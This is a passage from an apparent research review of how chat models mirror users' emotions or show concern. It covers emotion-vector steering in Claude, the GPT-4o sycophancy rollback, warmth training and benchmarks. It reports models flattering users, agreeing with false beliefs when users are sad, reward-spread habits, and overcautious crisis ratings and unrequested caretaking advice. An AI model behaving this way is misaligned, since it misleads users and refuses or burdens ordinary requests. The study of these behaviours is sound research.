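Sofroniew and colleagues also changed a single detail in otherwise identical messages. In one example, a user who feels "really great" has taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and wants help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which could be fatal. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, but the "terrified" vector was more active with the higher dose, especially just before the reply. The difference appeared mainly in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

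If Claude only mirrored the user's mood, the dose shouldn't have mattered, but Claude's internal activity reflected a danger that the user hadn't noticed. In a shorter version of the message that mentions back pain but not a good mood, the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell as the dose increased.

The "terrified" vector also rose while Claude was still processing the cheerful user's words. Activity during a user's message can therefore reflect an assessment of the situation as well as the user's mood. This makes the eight-message experiment harder to interpret, because part of what the researchers measured at the end of the user's statement may have been Claude's view of the user's problem.

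*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) goes further and argues that this method can't distinguish emotions from the situations that usually accompany them. On this view, the "terrified" vector might represent mortal danger rather than terror. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings in their stories may have affected the vectors. In studies of mirroring, this is the same shared-topic problem, and it affects measurements of the model's activity as well as its text.

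Another pair of messages comes closer to changing the user's mood. In both, a user who has been married for ten years describes the same anniversary party and asks what to do, but one says things have been "really good" lately and the other says "really hard." The "happy" vector was substantially more active before the reply to the user whose marriage was going well. This could be mirroring, but a couple in trouble may also need different advice about a party. Neither pair changes the user's mood while keeping the facts the same. A test could do this by having the user take a safe dose in both messages and feel cheerful in one and miserable in the other.

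The party example also shows how an earlier remark can affect a later reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that Claude keeps a lasting record of anyone's mood active throughout a conversation, though they say they may have missed one that takes a more complex form. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. But a language model can draw on any earlier part of the conversation still in its context, so it can retrieve a mood when it becomes relevant. An assistant that sounds gloomy for ten messages may be responding to the same sad remark each time, rather than staying in a gloomy state.

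### Separate vectors for the two speakers

If a model used the same activity to represent a user's sadness and to write sadly, reading a sad message might be enough to make its reply sad. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They made one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party.

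The two sets of vectors were nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles), so activity along one adds almost nothing along the other. While writing, a model can therefore represent "the other speaker is sad" without also representing "the current speaker is sad".

The distinction depends on whose turn it is, not on who is human. The vector for a sad human during the human's turn was very similar to the one for a sad AI during the AI's turn. It also made little difference whether the dialogues were between a human and an assistant or between two people with generic names. Claude seems to use the same representations for its own conversations as for any dialogue between two characters, and it probably learned most of them in pretraining.

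Next, the researchers added these vectors to Claude's activity while it replied to "Hi, Claude," a method called steering. The greeting contained no emotion, so any emotion in the reply had to come from the steering.

| Emotion | When added as the current speaker's | When added as the other speaker's |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous | Claude hesitates over whether to say anything | Claude tells the user not to worry and offers help |
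| Afraid | Claude begs for help | Claude tells the user that they are safe |
| Angry | Claude taunts the user | Claude apologises for the inconvenience |
| Happy | Claude welcomes the user enthusiastically | Claude says that it is thrilled to help |

In the first three rows, steering with the other speaker's emotion produced a complementary response. With happiness, Claude sounded happy either way. Similarly, Zhang and Zhong found that the replies of two small models matched joy far more often than anger. But these rows are single examples, and some others made little sense. For instance, when steered with the other speaker's surprise, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

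The current-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, but some pairs of different emotions were more alike. The vector for an angry other speaker was closest to the current speaker's "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For an other speaker who was afraid, the closest were "valiant", "paranoid" and "vigilant", with "afraid" in sixth place, which may be a slight sign of something like emotional contagion. A nervous other speaker was closest to "impatient" and "grumpy". These similarities were all modest, with none above 0.36 on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Some are hard to explain, such as the link between a happy other speaker and "disgusted".

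Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47). Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may represent a kind of regulation, in which one speaker balances the other's excitement or lethargy. They found no such relationship for valence (r = 0.07), but valence could still carry over for some emotions, because opposite patterns can cancel out. An amused speaker was paired with another pleasant emotion, while a loving one was paired with grief.

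One of their transcripts fits this pattern. A user was wildly excited to be talking to an AI, and Claude responded warmly. The "happy" vector was active during both turns, but the "calm" vector was active only during Claude's. Claude seems to have matched the user's valence but not their arousal.

The arousal result describes how the vectors are arranged, not how Claude's replies change when a user becomes more excited. The dialogues could also have biased the result, because Claude wrote them and may have been better at writing natural pairings, such as a panicking person and a calm AI, than the reverse. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that such a bias would still reveal something about Claude's expectations, but expectations about fictional dialogues are weaker evidence than actual replies.

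### Anger that the reply doesn't express

Another experiment helps answer whether a calm reply means the model failed to detect the user's anger. Sofroniew and colleagues created dialogues in which a character had reason to feel one emotion but showed another. In one, Cameron has been passed over for promotion again and badly needs the money, but discusses it calmly with a colleague. The vectors from these dialogues tended to be active when the context implied an emotion that nobody expressed, for example when someone insisted that they weren't angry.

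When users insulted Claude or threatened to have it shut down, it usually replied very calmly. During these replies, the vector for unexpressed anger was active, but the ordinary "angry" vector wasn't. The unexpressed-anger vector was inactive when users described cruelty to other people, and Claude expressed its negative reaction openly in those cases. Once the researchers had removed its overlap with the ordinary vectors, it was also inactive after calm or neutral messages.

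This suggests that Claude's calm reply to an insult differs internally from its calm reply to a grocery list. If so, Claude's lack of anger isn't due to a failure to detect the user's hostility. The evidence is somewhat ambiguous, though, because the vectors for unexpressed emotions were also active after some strongly positive messages, and Sofroniew and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Warmth, flattery and harshness

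The vectors also affect what Claude tells users. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while it responded to people who made unlikely claims or pushed back against its answers. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and proposed a dated test. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and suggested painting scenes of joy and healing. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly and, unlike the unsteered reply, did not acknowledge the user's fear.

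Subtracting the "calm" vector had the largest effect. Claude swore, switched to capital letters and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately. Claude sounded at least as agitated as the frightened user, so some of its usual composure seems to depend on activity that steering can remove.

These results suggest how a user's distress might have softened the advice in the experiments by Shin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Distress could increase the "loving" vector's activity, which could make Claude more willing to agree. Li and colleagues tested the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that it dropped more of its criticism when users disclosed distress. But Sofroniew and colleagues tested only whether the vector affects agreement, not whether distress increases its activity. To test that, they would need to compare the vector's activity for distressed and neutral versions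 of the same request. They could then hold the vector at its neutral level and see whether the criticism returned.

Steering also doesn't show how much a vector contributes to ordinary replies. The painting examples used a strength of 0.1, meaning that the vector added or subtracted was a tenth of the usual size of the model's activity at that layer. A user's message may never shift the activity that far along the "loving" vector.

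The result is compatible with warm replies that aren't sycophantic, such as Claude Opus 4.8's reply to a distressed user. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training might separate warmth from sycophancy, so that a model could disagree honestly and still be kind.

### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same messages to versions of Claude from before and after post-training, and measured activity along the vectors just before each reply. After post-training, Claude had more activity along "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and less along "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". Overall, valence and arousal both fell.

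Post-training caused very similar changes for neutral questions and emotionally charged messages (r = 0.90), though the changes were somewhat larger for the charged ones. It therefore seems to have changed Claude's usual mood more than its response to the user's mood.

Some individual examples do look like reduced mirroring. When a user called Claude the wisest AI they had ever met and "basically perfect", the earlier version said it was flattered but denied being perfect. The finished version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Its "jubilant" and "ecstatic" vectors were also less active, which Sofroniew and colleagues interpret as a result of training Claude not to mirror flattery.

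In another example, a user had stopped talking to most people because they felt only Claude understood them. Post-training increased the "weary" and "gloomy" vectors, although the user hadn't mentioned being tired. The post-trained model told the user directly that it was worried about their isolation, a reply that wasn't gloomy in the ordinary sense. The two vectors may correspond more to seriousness than to weariness or gloom here, which is another reason not to take their names too literally.

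The comparison assumes that a vector means the same thing before and after post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this reasonable, partly because the vectors gave sensible results in both versions of the model, but they didn't make a separate set for the earlier version.

### Emotion circuits in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so they can't check these results directly. They can study open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. Hollowell's replication does this, and *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) extends it to several versions of Google's Gemma 2. Both studies examine how the vectors are arranged but don't test whether they affect replies.

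Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, tested this in Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told the model to respond to each version with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. For each event, they subtracted the model's average activity across the six emotions from its activity for each emotion. This removed the event's own contribution, so the resulting vectors should be less affected by topic than vectors from separate stories about sad or happy characters.

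When Wang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a vector, the model expressed the intended emotion in 91 percent of new cases. They then identified the components that contributed most to each emotion. Disabling the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion in the model's activity, while disabling dozens more made little further difference. Adjusting a whole circuit of these components produced the intended emotion 99.65 percent of the time, compared with 98.96 percent when they asked the model for it. They repeated the work with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

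The researchers chose the emotion in these experiments, so the circuits can help explain how a model produces an angry reply, but not when a user's anger leads to one. When Wang and colleagues asked the Llama model for a particular emotion, its overall success rate was so high that the rate for anger must also have been above 90 percent. Yet the same model rarely answered angry messages angrily in Zhang and Zhong's experiment.

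Other groups have also used steering to control emotion in text from models other than Claude. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that steering worked in several languages, though its effect was weakest in Hindi. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) steered models with emotion features found by a different method.

It is less clear how much a model relies on emotion vectors when it reads a message. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, made vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, then removed activity along them while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Removing any activity might do some damage, so for comparison they removed all activity along sets of random directions. For each tweet, they adjusted how much they removed along the emotion vectors to make the two changes about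 equally large. Removing the emotion-related activity lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points more than the random removal in the smaller model, and 1.1 points more in the larger one. With sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and could have been due to chance.

Khan and colleagues also tried steering, with 50 random directions for comparison. Their vector for valence changed the models' judgments more than the most effective random direction did, but only after they had removed the patterns found in neutral text. Small models that sort tweets are very different from Claude replying to a distressed user, but in both cases a change in the output after steering is much better evidence that an emotion plays a role if random changes of the same size don't have a similar effect.

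## Why would training produce mirroring or caretaking?

A chat model could learn to respond to a user's mood from human writing in pretraining, from examples and rewards in post-training, or from its developer's instructions. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so most explanations of mirroring and caretaking rely on a few documented facts and much inference.

### Human writing

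Models could plausibly learn to mirror by predicting human conversations, but none of the studies described so far tested this directly. Hollowell found emotion vectors in a model that had only been pretrained, so a model can learn to represent emotions from text alone. That finding doesn't show that pretraining also teaches a model to respond sadly to a sad user.

A direct test would compare a model before and after post-training. Researchers could give both versions the opening of a conversation, vary the first speaker's mood and measure the tone of the second speaker's lines. If the earlier version mirrored mood more strongly, the mirroring would probably come from human text, and post-training would have reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar, but they mainly measured the model's internal activity.

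A model might also learn from human text to go easy on people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. They hypothesise that warm language and this softening occur together in the text that models learn from, so training a model to produce more of one will also increase the other. They tested this prediction in the experiment described below, but didn't examine the text itself.

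### Replies that users like

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

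Suppose, for example, that a user is furious with their boss and wants to resign by email tonight. In one reply, the assistant calmly suggests waiting until morning, while in another it expresses the same outrage and drafts the email.

| | Calm reply | Outraged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if user feedback counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
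| Total if user feedback counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal favours the calm reply throughout, but once user feedback has enough weight, training favours the outraged one.

A thumbs-up also comes too early to reflect the consequences. A user may like a reply that shares their outrage, then regret the email they sent because of it. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

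OpenAI could inspect the training, so its account is good evidence that rewarding users' approval can make a model more agreeable. But the company called this an early assessment, and the update also involved changes to memory and fresher data, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about mirroring because it gives no measurements that separate mirroring from agreement. A reply can fuel someone's anger by sounding angry or by calmly agreeing with their complaints. OpenAI was researching "mirroring and emotional reliance", but this wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. Those checks included a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

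Feedback later affected GPT-5 too. In an announcement quoted by a user in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said it was making the model warmer because people had found it too formal. It planned small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. If everyone gets the same friendly touches, ChatGPT becomes warmer overall but doesn't necessarily follow users' moods more closely.

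Preference training might even reduce mirroring. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training leaves models moderately satisfying to many users rather than very satisfying to any one of them. If some raters want commiseration and others want a quick answer, the safest reply may be one mild sentence of sympathy followed by the answer. That might explain the stock sympathy that Lv and colleagues blame on post-training, though it isn't obvious why rewarding preferred replies would produce phrases that did badly in their test. Perhaps raters find "I understand how you feel" kind because they see it only once, and it starts to seem hollow when users see it every day.

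### "Match the user's vibe"

Instructions in the system prompt are another possible source of mirroring. Willison compared two versions of GPT-4o's system prompt obtained by a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules). The earlier version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The later version replaced this with instructions to be warm but honest, direct and professional, and to avoid "sycophantic flattery".

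The earlier wording is close to a direct request for mirroring. It doesn't distinguish a user's slang from their mood, or joy from despair, so a model that followed it literally would sound gloomy with a gloomy user. It should therefore make the mirroring slope steeper. The later wording sets roughly the same tone for everyone, so it should mostly affect how warm the model usually sounds.

Prompts obtained this way can contain errors, but OpenAI confirmed that it changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, before it began restoring the old model on Monday. It said the prompt change reduced much of the harm. Willison also quotes a remark, apparently from someone at OpenAI, that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects".

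It is unclear whether the request to match the user's vibe caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's longer account is mostly about rewards, and the company replaced the model as well as the prompt. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training and its system prompts. Any improvement on Sunday night could also have come from the new warning against flattery rather than the removal of the old line.

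OpenAI could test which prompt change affected the slope by running the April model with the old prompt, then with only the vibe line removed, and then with only the warning added. Each version would get happy and sad versions of the same requests. OpenAI's published account includes no such comparison.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on training models to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with changes such as more empathy, informal wording and validating language, while preserving its content. They then trained five models (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-32B) on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

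Next, the researchers tested the original and warm versions on questions with known answers. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task, and the warm models made more errors on all four tasks.

| Task | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

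After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 percentage points. The larger rise of 10 to 30 points in their abstract presumably describes particular models and conditions.

They also tested whether it mattered what users disclosed about themselves, by adding a first-person sentence to each question. The sentence described the user's emotions, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake.

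| What the user added | Gap in errors between warm and original models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| All three emotions (sadness, anger, happiness) | 8.87 points |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 points |
| Relationship with the model | 6.55 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |

Sadness seems to account for nearly all of the effect of emotion. If the three emotions count equally, anger and happiness average about 7.4 points, the same as no emotion at all. (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper, compared sadness with a baseline of 6.8 points, so the increase looked larger.)

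The sentences about stakes are a rough substitute for a placebo disclosure. They made the message longer and more personal but left the gap between the two versions unchanged, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result for sadness. The table gives only that gap, though, not how much sadness affected the original models.

The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when users suggested a wrong answer, and to 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

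Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and maths, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of retraining also raised error rates, though less consistently.

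Ibrahim and colleagues make a strong case that training a model to sound warm can change what it tells people, especially sad people. Zhao and colleagues found that a sentence about the user's mood barely affected the accuracy of ordinary models. Both studies used Llama and Qwen models, so that stability may depend on how developers train their models.

But the experiment doesn't show that warmth training causes mirroring. The warm models may have become friendlier to everyone by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues could check this by scoring the tone of the replies to the sad, angry and happy versions of each question.

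Companies may also use more sophisticated training that avoids the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

### Written principles and excessive caution

Developers also write principles for how their models should behave and use them in training. When OpenAI designs rewards, it considers, among other things, whether replies follow its Model Spec, a public document of such principles. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the February 2025 version for OpenAI's aim of making models "empathetic" and "engaging", and a 2024 Anthropic post for the aim of a "warm relationship" with users.

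None of these aims requires mirroring, since a model can be warm to a panicking user by staying calm. Anthropic's principles on wellbeing and excessive engagement could more easily encourage caretaking, because each gives a model a reason to suggest a break.

However, a written principle doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI wrote that its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before releasing the April update.

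Training could also produce caretaking if it penalises a model more for ignoring someone in trouble than for showing concern to someone who is fine. Lv and colleagues had models rate the severity of psychological crises on a five-level scale. When the signs conflicted, most models overestimated the danger. Several gave an elevated risk rating to a user who was frustrated about work stress but looking forward to a holiday. Lv and colleagues think this fits training methods that penalise missed crises more heavily than false alarms.

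If overlooking a user who needs help is ten times as bad as bothering one who doesn't, a model that minimised expected harm would offer help whenever the chance that the user needed it was above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Near that threshold, about ten of every eleven users who were offered help wouldn't need it. If the same applied to tiredness, a model would tell many users who weren't tired to go to bed.

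This is an extrapolation, because Lv and colleagues tested judgments about crises, not replies to tired users. They also compared finished models, so they couldn't vary the penalty to see whether the ratings changed.

Rewards based on users' approval would probably discourage badly timed advice, because a user whom Claude tells to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning is more likely to press thumbs-down than thumbs-up. Caretaking therefore seems more likely to come from rewards based on a developer's principles, while mirroring could easily come from rewards based on what users like. No company has published the data needed to check this.

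### Benchmarks that reward matching

Developers use test scores to judge new versions of their models, and they could also use a benchmark's scoring rules directly as a reward. There is no evidence that any developer has trained a model on the two benchmarks below, but their scoring rules show what a model trained on them would learn.

In LikeBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays users with 50 different personalities. Each user chats with the model under test for ten sessions and scores its replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including "emotional adaptation". In the rubric's example for this quality, a user has finally got into MIT. The top-scoring reply, described as "Perfect emotional mirroring", congratulates them in capital letters and asks how they are celebrating. A calmer but still delighted reply gets only 4 because it is "slightly more measured than the user's peak enthusiasm".

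A model trained on these scores would learn that it loses a point for damped mirroring. It would also learn to copy style, since other parts of the rubric reward matching the user's slang, emojis and preferred length.

The rubric is less clear about unhappy users. A reply can get full marks for empathy that suits the situation, so a calm reply to a panicking user could qualify. But replies that "contradict user feelings" get the lowest score, and a strict judge might give that score to a reply that tells the user there is nothing to fear. The rubric's only example is about joy, so it doesn't help here.

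Lv and colleagues describe emotion matching as "unlike simple mirroring", but they praise the good reply about the cancelled amusement park trip for a subdued tone that "mirrors the user's disappointment". A model trained on this rubric would still learn to move towards a sad user's mood, but it would also have to respond to the details of what happened. A cheerful pep talk would score badly on both benchmarks.

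Despite these similarities, the benchmarks disagree about which models do well. Four models took both tests.

| Model | Emotional adaptation in LikeBench (1 to 5) | Emotion matching in English, from Lv and colleagues (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.93 | 653 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.88 | 1,045 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.72 | 1,090 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.05 | 816 |

GPT-5 scores lowest on the other test and highest on LikeBench, though its LikeBench lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is within the margin of error. The rubrics may not be the only reason for the difference, since LikeBench uses long conversations and has the simulated user do the scoring. Rahman and colleagues checked conversations from five of the 50 personalities by hand and report strong agreement with the automatic scores, but give no figure. A developer could conclude that GPT-5's emotional tone needed the least work of the four models or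 the most, depending on the test.

### How a reward spread goblins

Even if a developer rewards the right thing, the model may learn a related habit and use it in the wrong places, as ChatGPT did with its goblin metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives evidence that the reward for the "Nerdy" personality caused the habit.

OpenAI first noticed the habit after launching GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. It later found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. By these figures, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies, on average. The personality's system prompt called for playful language, which explains some of this.

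To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured replies with either word in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI also found that as the words became more common during training in replies with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was used.

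The parallel rise alone would be weak evidence, because something else in training could have increased both. But OpenAI also found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. This suggests a loop in which the reward makes a model mention creatures more often, some of its replies become training examples, and the next model mentions creatures even more. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

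Northeastern Global News (2026) interviewed the researcher Riedl, who pointed out that people may reward a reply for its accuracy, its tone or how well it supports their beliefs. A developer who sees only the rating can't tell which of these led to it. If raters liked replies that comforted exhausted users, training might reinforce the comfort, a weary tone or a closing line about getting some sleep. Any of these could then appear in replies to users who aren't tired.

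Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a similar investigation of Claude's advice to sleep, so this remains a guess. The company could test it by adding "get some rest" to half of a set of replies to the same request and checking whether any of its reward signals scored those higher. It could also count how often such phrases appear in its example answers, including answers to people who never mentioned being tired.

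## How can mirroring be told apart from concern?

A model trained on replies that comfort tired users may learn to sound caring without learning when anyone needs care. Concern could mean that the model feels something for its users, or that its replies depend on what would help or harm them. Text alone can't show whether a model has feelings, because a program that has learned from human writing can produce caring sentences with or without them. But researchers can test for the second kind of concern by changing what would help or harm the user and checking whether the reply changes too.

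Psychologists often define concern as both a feeling about someone's welfare and a readiness to act to improve it. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) define it this way in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, where they divide empathy into recognising another person's emotion, sharing it, and being concerned about the person. In people, the feeling and the readiness usually occur together, but a chat model might reliably act in a user's interest without feeling anything.

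### Is empathy without feeling still empathy?

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argued that an AI's empathy can't do what human empathy does. She gave two reasons why people like an AI's empathic replies only until they learn the source. First, someone who knows that an AI wrote the words no longer senses that anybody shares their pain or joy. Second, human empathy is demanding and limited, so it shows the recipient that they matter to the person giving it. An AI spends no time or emotional effort, and Rubin and colleagues (who include Perry) add that it would respond with similar enthusiasm to anyone else. By this standard, no wording could count as concern, because a model puts no more effort into "please don't drive tonight" than into "have a nice trip".

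Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that whether empathy has value can't depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doesn't believe in it. Attitudes can also change. In an experiment they cite, people led to expect a caring motive from an AI found it more empathetic. They also doubt that empathy has to be scarce. In another study, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group, and it is hard to believe that this made the hugs less genuine.

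The hugs are a good argument against requiring scarcity, but the people who gave them presumably still cared. Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI that treats its user as more important than anyone else. That might make the user feel special, but it doesn't answer Perry's point about effort, because the AI wouldn't have to make any.

Later experiments support Perry's observation about recipients. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who found identical AI-generated replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests this is because people use human empathy to judge how close someone is to them and how much commitment to expect later, and can infer less from empathy that is automated or takes little effort. This work concerns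 only how much people value a reply. A warning about driving while tired is equally correct whoever wrote it, although people may be less likely to follow it if they think nobody is worried about them.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) emphasize that practical point in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*. They cite research in which patients told doctors more, and trusted them more, when they sensed that the doctor was emotionally attuned or genuinely worried. In one of their examples, a patient may have grown depressed because exhaustion keeps them from working, or may feel exhausted every morning because they are thinking about depressing parts of their life. The doctor needs to know which came first, but patients may only hint at such things until they sense that the doctor is really listening.

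Montemayor and colleagues conclude that empathic AI is "either impossible or unethical". In their view, an AI can't empathise because it lacks motivated attention. It has no intention to help anybody, so nothing guides it towards the details that matter, and any helpful reply is an accident. Their argument doesn't depend on an AI's lack of inner experience, and they write that the person who gives empathy needs no special subjective state. They think a convincing imitation would be unethical because it could deceive patients and lower what people expect of human carers. They would accept a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their emotions, as long as nobody calls it empathy.

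"Accident" seems too strong. A smoke alarm goes off in a fire by design, even though it doesn't want to save anyone. Montemayor and colleagues could answer that an alarm detects only the danger its designers had in mind, and that a system with no intention to help will miss an unusual case that a caring nurse would notice. Researchers could test this prediction about behaviour with dangers that are rare or that users mention only in passing.

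Researchers also disagree about definitions. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring an AI to feel something too sets a stronger standard than usual. *Why care resists coding* describes care as a relationship in which the carer is answerable to the patient. On this account, an AI that replaces a carer has no such role, however good its replies are.

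In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) set aside whether an AI can have empathy. They think its expressions of empathy can help people. Health professionals who compared answers to medical questions on Reddit rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of physicians. An AI also doesn't get tired of listening, and people are often more willing to disclose personal information to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged. Two participants quoted in *Cautious optimism* gave the same reason.

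Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with physicians is weaker than it sounds, because the raters were onlookers and not the people who had asked for help. They also warn that expressions of empathy could make users easier to manipulate, and that an AI that sympathises with everything might validate someone's desire to exploit a partner. So even someone who accepts their main argument needs to know whether a model gives good advice along with its sympathy.

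### The case against "I understand"

Others object to the empathetic phrases themselves. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, spent 18 months with seven peer counsellors who wrote therapy prompts for chat models and tested them in 110 self-counselling sessions. Three licensed psychologists also assessed 27 simulated sessions. These practitioners called phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" deceptive empathy, on the grounds that the model has no self for "I" to refer to. In one simulated session, the model wrote "Oh, dear friend. I see you" to a bereaved user.

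One psychologist gave the example of a patient who says they couldn't sleep all night. A therapist might gently answer that they have had sleepless nights too, which is usually true and makes the patient's experience feel more normal. The same answer would be false if a model gave it, as would the reply "I'm tired too".

Inzlicht and colleagues agree that it is dishonest to hide from users that an AI wrote the reply, but they disagree with the practitioners about whether telling users is enough. When they tried ChatGPT, it used words that suggested it shared their feelings but also said it couldn't share feelings the way humans do. For the practitioners, such a disclaimer wouldn't help much, because the misleading sentence would still be there.

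But the practitioners didn't want models to be cold either. When a model told a lonely, depressed user that it couldn't help, one psychologist called the reply abandonment and said the model should have given a crisis number "with empathy and compassion". A model can meet both demands by describing the user's situation rather than its own, as in "That sounds like a lonely night".

The study by Iftikhar and colleagues is qualitative and used old models (GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3). It records what practitioners thought of the phrases, which isn't evidence that users were deceived. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) says researchers still need to measure how such an "illusion of understanding" affects users' judgment.

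Much of this dispute is about what counts as "empathy". *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests looking at the capabilities associated with empathy instead of searching for "true" empathy. For an assistant with tired users, one important capability is noticing when tiredness matters.

### Separating mood from need

Mirroring is a response to how a user sounds, while concern, in the sense that researchers can test, is a response to what the user needs. People in trouble often sound upset, so a test to tell the two apart has to include people who sound fine but are at risk, and people who sound terrible but aren't at risk.

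In the example below, every user ends with the same request, "Quick one, how do you spell 'accommodate'?"

| | Cheerful | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | "I feel amazing! I've been up all night and I'm about to drive home." | "I'm exhausted. I've been up all night and I'm about to drive home." |
| No particular risk | "I feel amazing! I slept nine hours and I'm about to drive home." | "I'm exhausted. I've been up all night and I'm about to go to bed." |

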